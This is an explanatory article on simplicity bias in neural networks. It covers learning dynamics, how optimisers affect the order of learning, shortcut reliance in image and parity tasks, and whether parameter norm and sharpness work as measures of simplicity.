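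The formula assumes uncorrelated inputs of equal variance, a small learning rate and starting weights that keep the patterns from interfering with each other. Saxe and colleagues found that it closely matched simulations that started from small random weights. They also found similar curves for a tanh network on the same task, but they warn that the similarity probably depends on the task.

This network learns patterns in order of strength, not simplicity, because each pattern is as simple as any other. The half-trained network is simple only because it has learned few of them. The strongest pattern in a training set need not be the one the developer cares about, since a photograph's background can vary with the label just as the animal does. Strength also can't fully explain the order in nonlinear networks, because Rahaman and colleagues' network fitted low-frequency waves before high-frequency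 ones even when the high-frequency waves had larger amplitudes.

### Plateaus and saddles

During training, the loss often stays almost flat for a long time, drops suddenly, and goes flat again. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains a Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2026) gives a single explanation for these plateaus and for why the learned solution grows more complex from one to the next. A saddle is a setting of the parameters where the gradient is zero even though some directions lead downhill, as at the top of a mountain pass. Near a saddle the gradient is tiny, so the parameters barely move and the loss plateaus.

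In this account, a pattern is simple if it needs few units. A unit is a neuron in an ordinary layer, a kernel (a small filter that the network applies across an image) in a convolutional layer, or an attention head in a transformer, the kind of network behind current chatbots. Attention heads control which parts of a text influence each other.

The first step in the argument is to show that the solutions of smaller networks are also points of zero gradient in a larger one. Suppose a network with one ReLU neuron has trained until its gradients are zero, and we add a second neuron whose incoming and outgoing weights are all zero. The output stays the same, so the first neuron's gradients are still zero. The second neuron's gradients are zero too, because the gradient of its incoming weights contains its outgoing weight as a factor, and vice versa. This point is usually a saddle, since a second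 neuron with suitable weights could reduce the loss. Repeating this step gives a series of saddles, one for each smaller network.

The second step is to find paths between the saddles. Two neurons with identical weights receive identical gradients, so they stay identical and act as a single neuron. A neuron whose weights are all zero also stays at zero. A wide network with duplicate or zero neurons therefore keeps behaving like a narrower one, and some of the paths it can follow while doing so lead from a saddle with h effective units to a saddle with h + 1.

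Training follows these paths only approximately, and only if one part of the network grows much faster than the rest. In linear networks, the data cause this difference in growth. Near a saddle, the strongest pattern the network hasn't yet learned grows fastest, and it grows in all the neurons at once. The neurons' weights therefore come to point in the same few directions, and together they form what mathematicians call a low-rank matrix. Each escape from a saddle typically adds one direction, or several if the data contain patterns of equal strength.

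In linear attention, a simplified form of attention without the usual nonlinearity, the starting weights cause training to pick up simple patterns first. A unit near zero grows roughly according to dv/dt = v², where v is the unit's size, so units that start larger pull ahead. For example, if one unit starts at 0.010 and another at 0.009, the second has reached only about 0.08 when the first reaches 1. One attention head becomes active while the others stay close to zero, so the weights are sparse, with a few large units and many negligible ones.

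The two causes lead to different predictions, which simulations matched. Making all patterns equally strong removed all the plateaus except the first in linear networks, but not in linear attention. Adding units made little difference in linear networks but shortened the plateaus in linear attention, because with more random starting values, the largest ones lie closer together. Larger random starting weights shortened the plateaus in both, as the formula for two layers also implies.

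The same account covers ReLU networks, which gain kinks (places where the output bends), and convolutional networks, which gain kernels. Networks with tanh or with large random starting weights probably do not move from saddle to saddle in general. Zhang, Saxe and Latham prove that the resting points and connecting paths exist in deep networks, but they analyse how training moves between them only for certain networks with two layers, and partly with heuristic arguments. In *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2026) extend the theory to the first escape in deep ReLU networks. They show that along the best escape route, the largest singular value in layer ℓ exceeds the others by a factor of at least ℓ^(1/4). This bound is only 2 in the sixteenth layer, so the guaranteed bias towards low rank is mild.

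This mechanism is plausible but not well established for large practical networks. Zhang and colleagues, in their work on polynomial representations, describe simplicity bias as more elusive in deep nonlinear networks than in simple models, because what a network learns depends in complex ways on architecture, data and optimisation.

### From word counts to longer dependencies

A language model learns to predict tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The simplest statistic of a text is how often each token occurs, and the next simplest is how often one token follows another. *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (Belrose et al., 2024) found that the Pythia language models learn these in that order. Longer sequences are difficult to count reliably, because a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens has 100 million possible pairs and a trillion possible triples.

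In *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers*, Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2024) built simplified transformers that can represent only dependencies among up to a fixed number of tokens. With n layers, the limit is 2^(n−1) + 1, so models with two, four and six layers can represent dependencies among up to 3, 9 and 33 tokens. They trained these models on TinyStories, a collection of short, simple stories, and used each one to rewrite test stories word by word. The resulting "clones" keep the statistics of the original text only up to that model's limit.

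They then trained an ordinary transformer to fill in hidden words in the original stories and tested it on the clones as it learned. Performance on the 3-token clone hardly changed after about 10,000 training steps. On the 9-token clone it improved until about 30,000 steps, and on the 33-token clone it was still improving when training ended at 100,000. A small GPT-style model, which predicts the next token, learned in the same order. It stopped improving on the low-order clones within 500 steps.

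The order of learning was visible even though the GPT-type model's loss on real text fell in one smooth curve. On artificial data, where tokens depended on each other in groups of four, the loss clearly plateaued at the levels of the best two-token and three-token approximations. A smooth loss curve on real text is therefore not evidence against learning in stages.

The models were small, with two or four layers, and the clones may contain correlations left over from how Rende and colleagues generated them. The result also concerns a narrow kind of simplicity, the number of tokens a dependency involves, so it provides little evidence about whether a language model learns simple goals or simple reasoning before complicated ones.

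### How the optimiser changes the order

Most of the theory above assumes plain gradient descent, but developers usually train language models with other optimisers (rules that turn gradients into parameter changes). Adam, the default for many years, divides each parameter's step by a running average of the recent size of its gradient. In its simplest form, it uses only the sign of each gradient, so every parameter moves by the same amount and a weak signal can change the network as fast as a strong one.

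In *The Rich and the Simple*, Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025) compared Adam with gradient descent on two classes of points in a plane. One class forms a cluster on the left, and the other forms two clusters on the right, one above the other. The best boundary between the classes is bent. They proved that a two-layer ReLU network trained with gradient descent learns a straight boundary based only on horizontal position, because the horizontal signal dominates. With the sign-only form of Adam, the network also uses vertical position and learns a bent boundary. In their simulations, this improved accuracy on ordinary test data by only 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points.

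The difference was much larger after a distribution shift. In one experiment, images of the digit 0 had a red patch in the corner, and images of 1 and 2 had a green patch. The researchers swapped the colours at test time. The network trained with SGD got 66.6% right, and the one trained with Adam got 86%. The SGD network also agreed with a linear model on 95.5% of test images, against 84% for Adam.

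Adam reduced networks' reliance on simple features but did not eliminate it. In one test, each image joined a handwritten digit to a photograph of a car or truck. The digit matched the label in 95% of training images, and the vehicle matched it in all of them. Accuracy on the worst group of test images was 0.8% with SGD and 14.2% with Adam, so both networks mostly followed the digit when the two disagreed. Adam also did better on Waterbirds and three other benchmarks with shortcuts, and on an artificial task with yes/no inputs, where it raised accuracy from 89.6% to 97.9%. The main proofs assume unlimited data, a fixed output layer and no running averages, which are a large part of how Adam works. Vasudeva and colleagues do not recommend Adam in every case, since a bias towards simple features can help when the test data resemble the training data.

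Muon, a newer optimiser used for models such as DeepSeek-V4, goes further. It treats each layer's weights as a matrix, splits the proposed update into independent directions, and makes them all about the same size. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) shows that in the two-layer linear network, all patterns grow at the same speed under a simplified version of Muon. The time to learn a pattern of strength s is proportional to √s, so weaker patterns finish first. A pattern of strength 3 takes about 1.7 times as long as one of strength 1, whereas under gradient descent it takes less than half as long. The network no longer passes near saddles, which makes training faster but removes the progression from simple to complex.

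Three small experiments suggest that this progression can be useful. In the first, the network saw handwritten digits, each with one bright pixel whose position also identified the digit. The network trained with SGD relied on the digit's shape for longer and still favoured it at the end of training, while the one trained with Muon ended up favouring the pixel. When the researchers made the pixel brighter, the ranking reversed and Muon did better on images without the pixel. They compared the optimisers at the point in training where each did best on those images, which a developer could not identify without knowing what shift to expect.

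The second experiment used a linear network with seven types of input and seven types of output, all connected through one shared layer. The underlying task was the same for every pairing, but training covered only 14 of the 49. SGD and simplified Muon both fitted the training data perfectly. Only the SGD network gave correct outputs for the other 35 pairings, because it had learned the common rule, while the Muon network had memorised the training pairings separately.

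In the third experiment, a two-layer transformer learned to count around a cycle of eight numbers in steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3. The version trained with SGD could also count in steps of −2, which it had never seen, almost as well as in steps of 2, while the one trained with Muon did poorly on steps of −2. Presenting the data in a helpful order did not fix Muon's problem in these experiments, but controlling the order in which the weights learned helped.

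These are all toy tasks, and nobody yet knows how to train large models stably with SGD, so the results are not a reason to give up Muon. They do help explain why studies disagree about whether SGD is more prone to learning shortcuts. Gradient descent favours the stronger feature. If that is a shortcut, such as a coloured patch or a very bright pixel, the network learns it, and an optimiser that spreads learning more evenly does better. If the shortcut is faint, gradient descent favours the robust feature instead. To predict which optimiser is safer, a developer would need to know how strong the shortcut is compared with the robust feature, which is hard to measure when the shortcut is unknown.

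### What remains when training ends

A network that learns simple patterns first may still eventually compute a complex function. Arpit and colleagues' networks eventually fitted the random labels too. In the two-layer linear network, the order in which the patterns are learned may not affect the final function. Given enough hidden units and time, the strong and weak patterns both reach full size, and gradient descent and simplified Muon arrive at the same function.

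The order in which a network learns patterns affects the result if training stops early. People often stop training when accuracy on held-back data is highest, which keeps the general patterns and leaves out much of the noise. But useful exceptions may look like noise at that point. In the Waterbirds data, for example, a network probably fits many of the exceptions to the background rule late. Stopping early could keep it from learning the examples that show why the rule is wrong, and accuracy on held-back data with the same mix of backgrounds would barely reveal the problem. Having too few hidden units has a similar effect. If Saxe and colleagues' linear network has fewer hidden units than there are patterns, it learns only the strongest ones.

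Underspecification is another case, and it can matter even with a large network and long training. In the experiment with 49 pairings, the common rule already fitted all the training data, so once the network had found it, no error remained to push it towards anything more complicated. The two optimisers fitted the data equally well but took different paths and ended with functions that disagreed on most of the unseen pairings. The order of learning can therefore help to decide which fitting function a network ends up with, but the first one it finds may not be the one people want.

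Networks strongly tend to learn simple patterns first, but there are known exceptions. On some arithmetic tasks, they appear to learn in the opposite order, memorising the training examples first and suddenly finding the general rule much later. Zhang and colleagues use this phenomenon as a test case.

Early patterns can last even when the final function is complex. Nakkiran and colleagues trained networks until they fitted every example, and found that the linear classifier still explained about as much of the networks' success on unseen images as it had earlier in training. This helps explain why networks still generalise after memorising their training examples, but a shortcut learned early could persist in the same way, even after the network memorises the examples that the shortcut gets wrong.

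## Networks often rely on the simplest feature alone

The third sense of simplicity bias is that a trained network often doesn't use all the features that predict the label. It may base its answers on the easiest one alone, even if another predicts the label equally well or better. This is different from learning an easy feature first, because a network that does that could still learn the others later and use them all.

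### Slabs, digits and vehicles

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built datasets in which they knew the complexity of every feature. They measured a feature's simplicity by the fewest linear pieces a decision boundary needs to classify as well as possible using that feature alone. Suppose a feature is a number between −1 and 1. If every example above 0.1 is a "yes" and every example below −0.1 is a "no", one threshold separates the classes. In a "slab" feature, the classes alternate along the line, so five slabs (yes, no, yes, no, yes) need four thresholds.

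One of their datasets has 50 features, one linear and 49 with five slabs each, and any one of them determines the label. After training, the researchers shuffled features by replacing a feature's value in each test example with the value from a randomly chosen example. This breaks the feature's link to the label and leaves the rest of the input unchanged. Shuffling the linear feature reduced the networks' score from 1.00 (perfect) to 0.50 (guessing), while shuffling all 49 slab features at once left it at 1.00. The result was the same with 249 slab features, and for fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks. The networks were able to learn the slab features, and reached 100% accuracy with them when the researchers removed the linear feature.

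A second dataset joins two pictures in each image. One class pairs a handwritten 0 with a photograph of a car, and the other pairs a 1 with a truck. Four standard image classifiers scored 1.00, and still did after the researchers shuffled the photographs between images. When they shuffled the digits instead, the scores fell to between 0.50 and 0.52, even though GoogLeNet, one of the four, classifies 95.4% of the photographs correctly when trained on them alone. Shuffling the photographs also hardly changed the networks' confidence, so a monitor that checks for low confidence would miss the conflict in an image that pairs a 0 with a truck.

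The bias can also reduce accuracy without any distribution shift. In a third dataset, the linear feature carries no information in 10% of examples, so it supports at most 95% accuracy, while each of 49 seven-slab features supports 100%. The researchers tried 180 combinations of training settings for each network, and the best results were only 94.0% to 94.9% accuracy on test data. Shuffling all the slab features barely changed this accuracy. The networks fitted 98.4% to 99.9% of the training examples, so they memorised most of the examples that the linear feature misclassified instead of using a slab feature to classify them.

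Reliance on one feature also makes a network easier to attack. An adversarial perturbation is a small, deliberate change to an input that makes the network give a wrong answer. A classifier that combined all d features of the first dataset would resist perturbations of a size proportional to √d, because an attacker would have to alter many features at once. A network that uses one feature can be fooled by a perturbation whose size does not grow with d. The researchers looked for a single perturbation that would fool a network on most of the joined images, and 99.3% of the perturbation they found fell on the digit.

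Shah and colleagues tried many standard remedies on their datasets. The shuffling results did not change with other common activation functions, the optimisers Adam and RMSProp, penalties on large weights, different sizes of starting weights, or dropout (randomly switching off neurons during training). Averaging the outputs of up to ten networks did not help on a dataset with one simple but noisy feature, because every network had learned that feature and made the same mistakes. Adversarial training (training on perturbed inputs) made the image classifiers much more robust to perturbations but did not make them use the photographs. The one partial success came from starting with a network that already relied on slabs, which used both features after more training with the linear feature present.

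Some of these negative results may be specific to the datasets. In the tests of Adam, every feature predicted the label perfectly, so the simple feature left no errors for a different optimiser to correct. Adam helped a little in Vasudeva and colleagues' version of the joined images, where the digit did not always predict the label. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) shifted networks' reliance towards either half of similar images by learning a new activation function, so SGD does not inevitably produce the preference for simple features.

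### A few directions out of thousands

Counting linear pieces works only when someone knows the features in advance. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, proposed a definition that applies to any dataset. It treats each input as a point in a space with d dimensions and looks for a small set of directions in that space. Let P be the operation that keeps only those directions, and P⊥ the operation that keeps everything else. For any two inputs x₁ and x₂, a network f with the bias satisfies

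f(Px₁ + P⊥x₂) ≈ f(x₁)

This means that the network's output for x₁ barely changes when we replace everything outside the chosen directions with the corresponding part of another input. The definition also requires that a second network, trained only on P⊥x, predicts the label well. Otherwise, the first network might be ignoring the rest of the input because that part contains nothing useful.

Morwani and colleagues prove that networks with one hidden layer of unlimited width can rely on the simplest feature alone. Their theorem covers data in which the features are independent of each other once the label is known. In this data, the simplest feature separates the classes with one threshold. No other feature can do so, but at least one can separate them with several thresholds. If training converges and some technical conditions hold, the network's output depends only on the simplest feature,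 however many others there are.

The proof uses an earlier result that such training finds the network with the largest margin for a fixed total size of weights. The margin is the lowest score the network gives the correct answer on any training example. That network puts all its weight into two kinds of neuron, which respond to the linear feature in opposite directions. A large margin does not keep the boundary far from the data in the input space, which is why small changes to an input can easily change the network's answer. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) drops the assumption that one feature separates the classes linearly, but does not explicitly identify which features the network learns.

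The researchers used a ResNet-50 already trained on a large image collection to turn each picture into 2,048 numbers. They kept it fixed and trained a small network with 100 hidden neurons on those numbers. The table shows the small network's accuracy before and after they swapped parts of the input between images. Imagenette is a set of ordinary photographs in ten classes.

| Dataset | Directions kept | No swap | Everything else swapped | Those directions swapped |
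|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagenette, two classes | 1 | 93.1% | 89.9% | 49.5% |
| Imagenette, ten classes | 10 | 79.5% | 75.9% | 9.3% |
| Waterbirds | 3 | 91.9% | 91.5% | 62.5% |
| Digits and vehicles | 1 | 99.7% | 94.2% | 55.2% |

A new network trained on what the first one discarded also reached high accuracy. (The 62.5% for Waterbirds is close to chance, since most of the birds are landbirds.)

This extends the finding to natural photographs, but a network can depend on few directions without depending on one feature in the everyday sense. A linear yes/no classifier always depends on a single direction, even if that direction combines an object's colour, shape and background. The stronger evidence is that the discarded directions were also useful. Even so, a network may respond internally to information that hardly affects its answers. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning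 in Neural Networks* (2026) reused the digits and vehicles and treated the leading components of a network's weights as its features. By that measure, networks do respond to the vehicle photographs.

### Gradient starvation

One explanation for why a network stops at the first good feature is gradient starvation, a term that *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced. The usual loss for a yes/no label is

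loss = log(1 + e^(−m))

where m is the network's score for the correct answer. In gradient descent, each example's effect on every parameter is proportional to 1/(1 + e^m). An example the network is unsure about (m = 0) has a factor of 0.5. Once an easy feature has raised the score to m = 5, the factor is about 0.007, so the example has roughly 75 times less influence on the weights that could have picked up a second feature. The factor never reaches zero, but learning the second feature becomes very slow.

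*Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki et al., 2020) illustrates this with a chess book in which a red arrow marks the best move in every position. A network that learns to follow the arrows makes no errors on the book, so training doesn't push it to learn chess. Pezeshki and colleagues consider learning the arrows harmless. The problem, in their view, is that the network doesn't also learn chess.

They also prove a version of the effect for very wide networks, whose output is approximately linear in the parameters. When two features partly occur in the same examples, making the stronger feature stronger reduces the trained network's response to the weaker one. In a demonstration, they took two interlocking classes of points in a plane and moved them slightly apart, until a straight line could just separate them. A network that had learned a curved boundary on the original points learned a nearly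 straight one on the shifted points, passing very close to them. Longer training, Adam and dropout did not restore the curved boundary.

Colored MNIST, the best-known test, is weaker evidence of simplicity bias than it looks, because colour predicts the training labels better than shape does. The network has to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9, and each digit is red or green. Colour matches the label in 80% to 90% of training images but only 10% of test images. A quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so shape predicts the training label at most 75% of the time. A standard network got 23.7% of the test images right, against 73.0% for one trained on grey images, but even an ideal learner with no preference for simple features would follow colour whenever colour and shape disagreed.

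Their experiment with photographs of celebrities is more informative because the network fails on a feature that is reliable in training. The task is to tell blond hair from dark, and only 0.85% of the training images show blond men. A standard network classified 94.6% of all test images correctly, but only 40.4% of those showing blond men, the worst group. Adding a penalty on large outputs, which stops the factor 1/(1 + e^m) from becoming tiny, raised accuracy on blond men to 83.2% and lowered overall accuracy to 91.6%. This supports the proposed mechanism, although the researchers used a variant of the penalty with four settings that they tuned separately.

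### Parity and noisy data

The slab datasets vary only how complex a feature is. In *Sometimes less is more*, Paren (2026) used parity functions to vary complexity and reliability separately. The input is a string of d bits, and the label indicates whether the number of ones in a hidden half of the positions is odd. Longer strings make the feature harder to learn because there are more possible halves. To make the feature less reliable, Paren made the label differ from the parity in a chosen share of examples. The study compared multilayer perceptrons (plain fully connected networks) with small GPT-style transformers in more than 50,000 training runs.

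Perceptrons and transformers both learned a 16-bit parity perfectly from 8,000 examples, about an eighth of the 65,536 possible strings. The simplicity bias is useful here, since memorising the examples would have fitted them equally well. With 80,000 examples, the perceptron could learn a 22-bit parity. The transformer did better with unreliable labels, which the perceptron tended to memorise, but had more trouble with long strings. Paren attributes both differences to a stronger simplicity bias in transformers. The comparison is confounded, because the transformers had about 35 times as many parameters at the same width setting and used a different learning rate and extra regularisation.

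Two experiments made features compete. The first paired an 8-bit parity that matched the label 85% of the time with a second parity of 6 to 12 bits, whose reliability varied from 50% to 100%. With at least 80,000 examples, both types of network learned to use the more reliable feature in every case. The extreme reliance on the simplest feature that Shah and colleagues found is therefore not universal, even on artificial data.

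In the second, five weak parities each matched the label 60% of the time, and one strong parity always matched it. If the weak features err independently, their majority vote is right about 68% of the time. With 8,000 examples, both types of network fitted nearly all the training data. But they struggled to use the strong feature once it had 10 bits or more, even though they could learn a 16-bit parity on its own. When every batch contained new examples, the perceptron improved, while the transformer often did worse.

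The weak features did the least harm when they were easiest, which is evidence against the idea that they crowded out the strong one. When the weak features had 2 bits each, the networks still learned strong features of up to 12 bits, but with weak features of 4 or 6 bits, they began to fail when the strong feature reached 10. Longer weak features also make the whole input longer, so some of the difficulty probably came from having more positions to search.

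Simplicity bias can also prevent transformers from learning the correct rule when the noise is in the inputs. In *Trapped by simplicity*, Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026) flipped random input bits during training, left the labels correct, and tested on clean inputs. This noise often makes a simpler function the best predictor. Suppose the correct answer is "yes" only when three bits are all 1, and each bit has a 30% chance of being flipped. If the noisy input is 111, the probability that the original was also 111 is 0.7³ ≈ 0.34, so the best guess is "no". The best rule for the noisy data is therefore "always no", which is wrong on one in eight clean inputs.

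Peters and colleagues trained transformers on noisy data from 3,200 random functions, each depending on five to eight input bits. The transformers predicted the noisy data almost as well as possible, but generally failed on clean inputs. Any learner that minimises its errors on the noisy data would end up with a rule simpler than the correct one, so this result alone does not show a simplicity bias. The researchers therefore built a test in which the correct function and a much simpler one predict the noisy data almost equally well. The transformers learned the simpler function. Rewarding them for functions whose output changes more often when one bit flips let them find the correct one, but only for a narrow range of reward sizes.

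Transformers did learn parity functions from noisy inputs, because parity remains the best predictor under this kind of noise. So the results are compatible with Paren's, and whether simplicity bias helps with noise depends on the target. Peters and colleagues suggest that language models may have similar trouble learning arithmetic from text with errors, but they tested only bit strings with fairly high noise.

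### Deciding in advance what is simple

Saying that a network chose a feature because it was simple predicts nothing if any chosen feature would have been called simple afterwards. Slabs avoid this problem because the number of thresholds is fixed before training. Ranking digits and vehicles by simplicity relies on intuition, though few people would dispute the ranking.

The evidence is less clear for texture and shape. When earlier experiments gave image classifiers pictures with the shape of one object and the texture of another, the classifiers mostly labeled them by texture. Shah and colleagues accordingly give texture as an example of a simple feature and shape as an example of a complex one. But *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) suppressed one kind of information at a time instead of forcing a choice, and found that classifiers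 relied mainly on local shape. Either local shape is also simple, or the classifiers were not relying on the simplest feature. Telling which is true requires a measure of simplicity chosen beforehand.

Candidate measures of simplicity also disagree on some functions. Paren lists several besides linear pieces, including low frequency, few parameters and low Kolmogorov complexity, and expects most of them to agree outside carefully constructed functions. Parity is an exception. A very short program can compute the parity of a 40-bit string, but flipping any bit changes the answer, so the function is as sensitive as possible. In *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (2022), transformers struggled with this function, while LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads a sequence step by step, learned it easily. When the label depended on only four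 of the 40 bits, the transformers succeeded and the LSTMs overfitted. How easily a network learns a function therefore depends on the network's architecture as well as the function.

Researchers can avoid this problem by setting how easy each feature is to use. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a feature's predictivity, or how often it gives the right label, from its availability, or how easily a network can extract it. They made a shortcut more available by multiplying its size in the input. When the shortcut was 64 times as large as the other feature but slightly less predictive (85% against 90%), networks relied on it more than the best possible classifier would. This bias was stronger in deeper networks and small in linear models. In artificial images, a standard classifier relied more on the colour of a larger shape than on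 the more predictive colour of a smaller one.

These experiments show that networks can prefer a feature defined in advance as easy to a more predictive one. But both features need only one threshold, so they are equally simple by Shah and colleagues' definition, and the preference came from their difference in size. More of the evidence fits the claim that networks rely on the most available feature than the claim that they rely on the simplest. Availability is hard to measure outside designed data, though. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) found that a shortcut's measured availability rose with its correlation with the true label, so the measure partly reflected predictivity.

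### When the simple feature is the robust one

The shuffling test on digits and vehicles can also be read more favourably. If a camera fault replaced every photograph with a random one, the networks that relied only on digits would be just as accurate, whereas a network that used both halves might make mistakes. Pezeshki and colleagues similarly note that gradient starvation can protect a network from weak features that would not generalise. Marty and colleagues consider cases in which the complex feature is the unreliable one, and the amount of training data influences which feature the network uses.

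Simplicity bias explains failures after distribution shifts only if shortcuts tend to be simpler than robust features, which Shah and colleagues present as a hypothesis. The known examples fit this hypothesis, but they are a biased sample. Researchers find a shortcut when a network has used it and failed, so complex spurious features that networks never picked up go unrecorded.

### Natural data and pretrained models

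Artificial datasets give each feature its own part of the input and often make every feature perfectly predictive. In natural data, features overlap, and the simple one usually has exceptions that push the network to learn others, so extreme reliance on the simple feature is less likely, though it can still happen. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) studied image domains where texture carries most of the information. The networks relied on a few low-frequency features, even though the many high-frequency ones predicted the label better.

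For large pretrained models, the evidence is thinner and more mixed. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) adjusted the strength of the bias in large vision models and compared their performance on many tasks. The best strength for classification after a distribution shift differed from the best strength for resisting adversarial perturbations. Burgert and colleagues found that the features models rely on also vary with the field. Models for ordinary photographs relied more on shape, those for medical images on colour, and those for satellite and aerial images on texture.

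Language models are harder to test, because no one can cleanly separate the features of a sentence and shuffle one of them. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) argues that they also rely on simple features, since recognising a familiar phrase lowers a model's loss even if it has not learned the meaning or reasoning behind the text. Repeating difficult examples more often reduced the loss on unseen text, as this account predicts, but the same improvement would occur if the model had seen too few difficult examples.

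## Measures computed on a trained network

Checking whether a trained network is simple requires a measure that can be computed from the network itself. Lempel–Ziv complexity doesn't work for large networks because it needs the network's output on every possible input, and counting slabs works only when someone has designed the features. In their work on polynomial representations, Zhang and colleagues say a better measure should apply across tasks and architectures, be practical to compute for large networks, and be usable as a training objective, which means gradient descent can lower it. Measures based on compression apply very widely, but they are hard to compute and rarely work as training objectives.

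The other candidate measures use either the network's parameters or its outputs. Parameters are easier to work with, but networks with very different parameters can compute the same function.

### Parameter norm

The parameter norm is the square root of the sum of the squared parameters. It is very easy to compute, and developers routinely penalise it during training, a practice called weight decay. Small weights limit how fast the output can change as the input changes, which gives some reason to connect the norm with simplicity.

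The norm is a flawed measure because rescaling a ReLU network's weights can change it without changing the network's function. A neuron with incoming weight w and outgoing weight a contributes a × max(0, wx) to the output. Multiplying w by ten makes the neuron's value ten times as large, and dividing a by ten cancels this. With w = a = 1 the norm is about 1.4, and with w = 10 and a = 0.1 it is about 10, but both networks give the same output for every input. *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) points out that each hidden neuron can be rescaled separately, so a network with a thousand hidden neurons has a thousand independent ways to do this.

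The smallest norm with which a network can compute a function does not have this problem, because it depends only on the function and the architecture. The theoretical results that connect small weights with short programs concern this minimum. A trained network's norm is only an upper bound on the minimum, much as the length of a known program is an upper bound on Kolmogorov complexity. The bound can be loose. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) reports that a transformer whose weights were set by hand to compute certain functions had a significantly higher norm than transformers that had learned the same functions.

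### Sharpness of the loss

Sharpness is how much the training loss rises when the parameters change slightly, and a solution with low sharpness is called flat. Some researchers measure the largest rise within a fixed distance, some measure the average rise over small random changes, and some use the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. The Hessian's trace is the sum of the curvature over all parameters, and its largest eigenvalue is the curvature in the direction where the loss curves most.

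The argument for flatness as a sign of simplicity is that a flat solution tolerates imprecise parameters, so it takes fewer digits to write down. Flat solutions also seem to occupy more of parameter space, which would make random draws more likely to land on them.

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, showed that rescaling undermines this argument too. Suppose the neuron above has one training example, with input 1 and correct output 1, and the loss is the squared error (aw − 1)². Both settings of the weights fit perfectly. Now raise the outgoing weight by 0.1:

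- With w = 1 and a = 1, the output becomes 1.1 and the loss rises to 0.01.
- With w = 10 and a = 0.1, the output becomes 2 and the loss rises to 1.

The second network is a hundred times as sharp by this test, although it computes the same function. Dinh and colleagues prove that in a ReLU network with one hidden layer, rescaling can make the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian arbitrarily large at any minimum where the Hessian isn't zero.

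Flatness can also be defined as the volume of the connected region around a minimum where the loss stays nearly constant. This definition counts all minima as equally flat, because the parameters can be rescaled indefinitely without changing the loss, which makes the volume infinite for every minimum (leaving out networks with a layer of zeros). The prior over functions avoids this problem because the bell curve from which the parameters are drawn gives very large values almost no probability.

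Adaptive sharpness, a common fix, changes each parameter in proportion to its size. Raising the outgoing weight by 10% takes it from 1 to 1.1 in the first network and from 0.1 to 0.11 in the second, and the output becomes 1.1 in both. *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization* (2026) removes the symmetries by treating all equivalent parameter settings as a single point, then measures curvature.

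Adaptive sharpness still depends on the scale of a classifier's scores. Once a classifier labels every training example correctly, multiplying all its scores by a constant above 1 pushes both the loss and the adaptive sharpness towards zero without changing any labels. Researchers can avoid this by standardising the scores before measuring sharpness.

### Whether flat solutions generalise better

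These repairs make sharpness a fairer measure, but it may still not predict test error. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023), in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, tested adaptive sharpness on several collections of trained models. One contained 56 image transformers, trained on the large photograph collection ImageNet, whose test errors ranged from 21.8% to 37.2%. Sharpness either had almost no relation to test error or had the opposite of the expected one, with the flattest models making the most errors.

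They also tested 72 versions of CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions. All but one were fine-tuned (trained further) on ImageNet. Sharpness did not predict which versions did best on ordinary ImageNet photographs, but sharper models consistently did better on sketches, artistic renditions and deliberately difficult photographs. The learning rate probably explains much of this. Fine-tuning with a high learning rate gave flatter models, but it also changed more of the features CLIP had learned from its much larger original dataset, and those features work better on unusual images.

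The most relevant test for reliability used 50 copies of BERT, an older language model, fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in their random seeds and did about equally well on ordinary test sentences. On sentences designed to expose shortcuts, their error rates varied widely, from 45% to 95% on one set. This is another case of underspecification. A useful measure would separate the good copies from the bad ones, but the rank correlation between sharpness and error never exceeded 0.04, on a scale where 1 means the two rankings agree completely and 0 means they are unrelated.

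Older studies, mostly of convolutional networks trained on small images, found that flat networks generalise better. Andriushchenko and colleagues partly reproduced this with 200 ResNet-18 classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. Flatter networks had lower test error within each group trained with the same data augmentation (randomly altered copies of the training images), but not when the groups were pooled. For 200 image transformers on the same data, the correlation between sharpness and test error fell as low as −0.68.

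Their analysis of a very small model suggests that no version of sharpness will work for all data. The model is linear, and each coefficient is the product of two weights. With suitable scaling, average sharpness equals the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, while worst-case sharpness equals the largest absolute value. Compare a model with coefficients (1, 0, 0, 0) to one with (0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4). The first is flatter on average (1 against 1.6), but the second is flatter in the worst case (0.4 against 1). Average sharpness is the better guide if the true rule uses few inputs, and worst-case sharpness if it uses many. A developer would have to know something about the true rule to choose between them.

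Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, propose that sharpness reflects the complexity of the learned function, and that the task may require this complexity. They trained small networks to separate two rings of points, one inside the other. As they moved the rings closer together, the networks became sharper, though every network still classified all the test points correctly. Giving some points random labels made the networks far sharper still. A sharp solution can therefore come from memorising noise or from drawing a tight but correct boundary.

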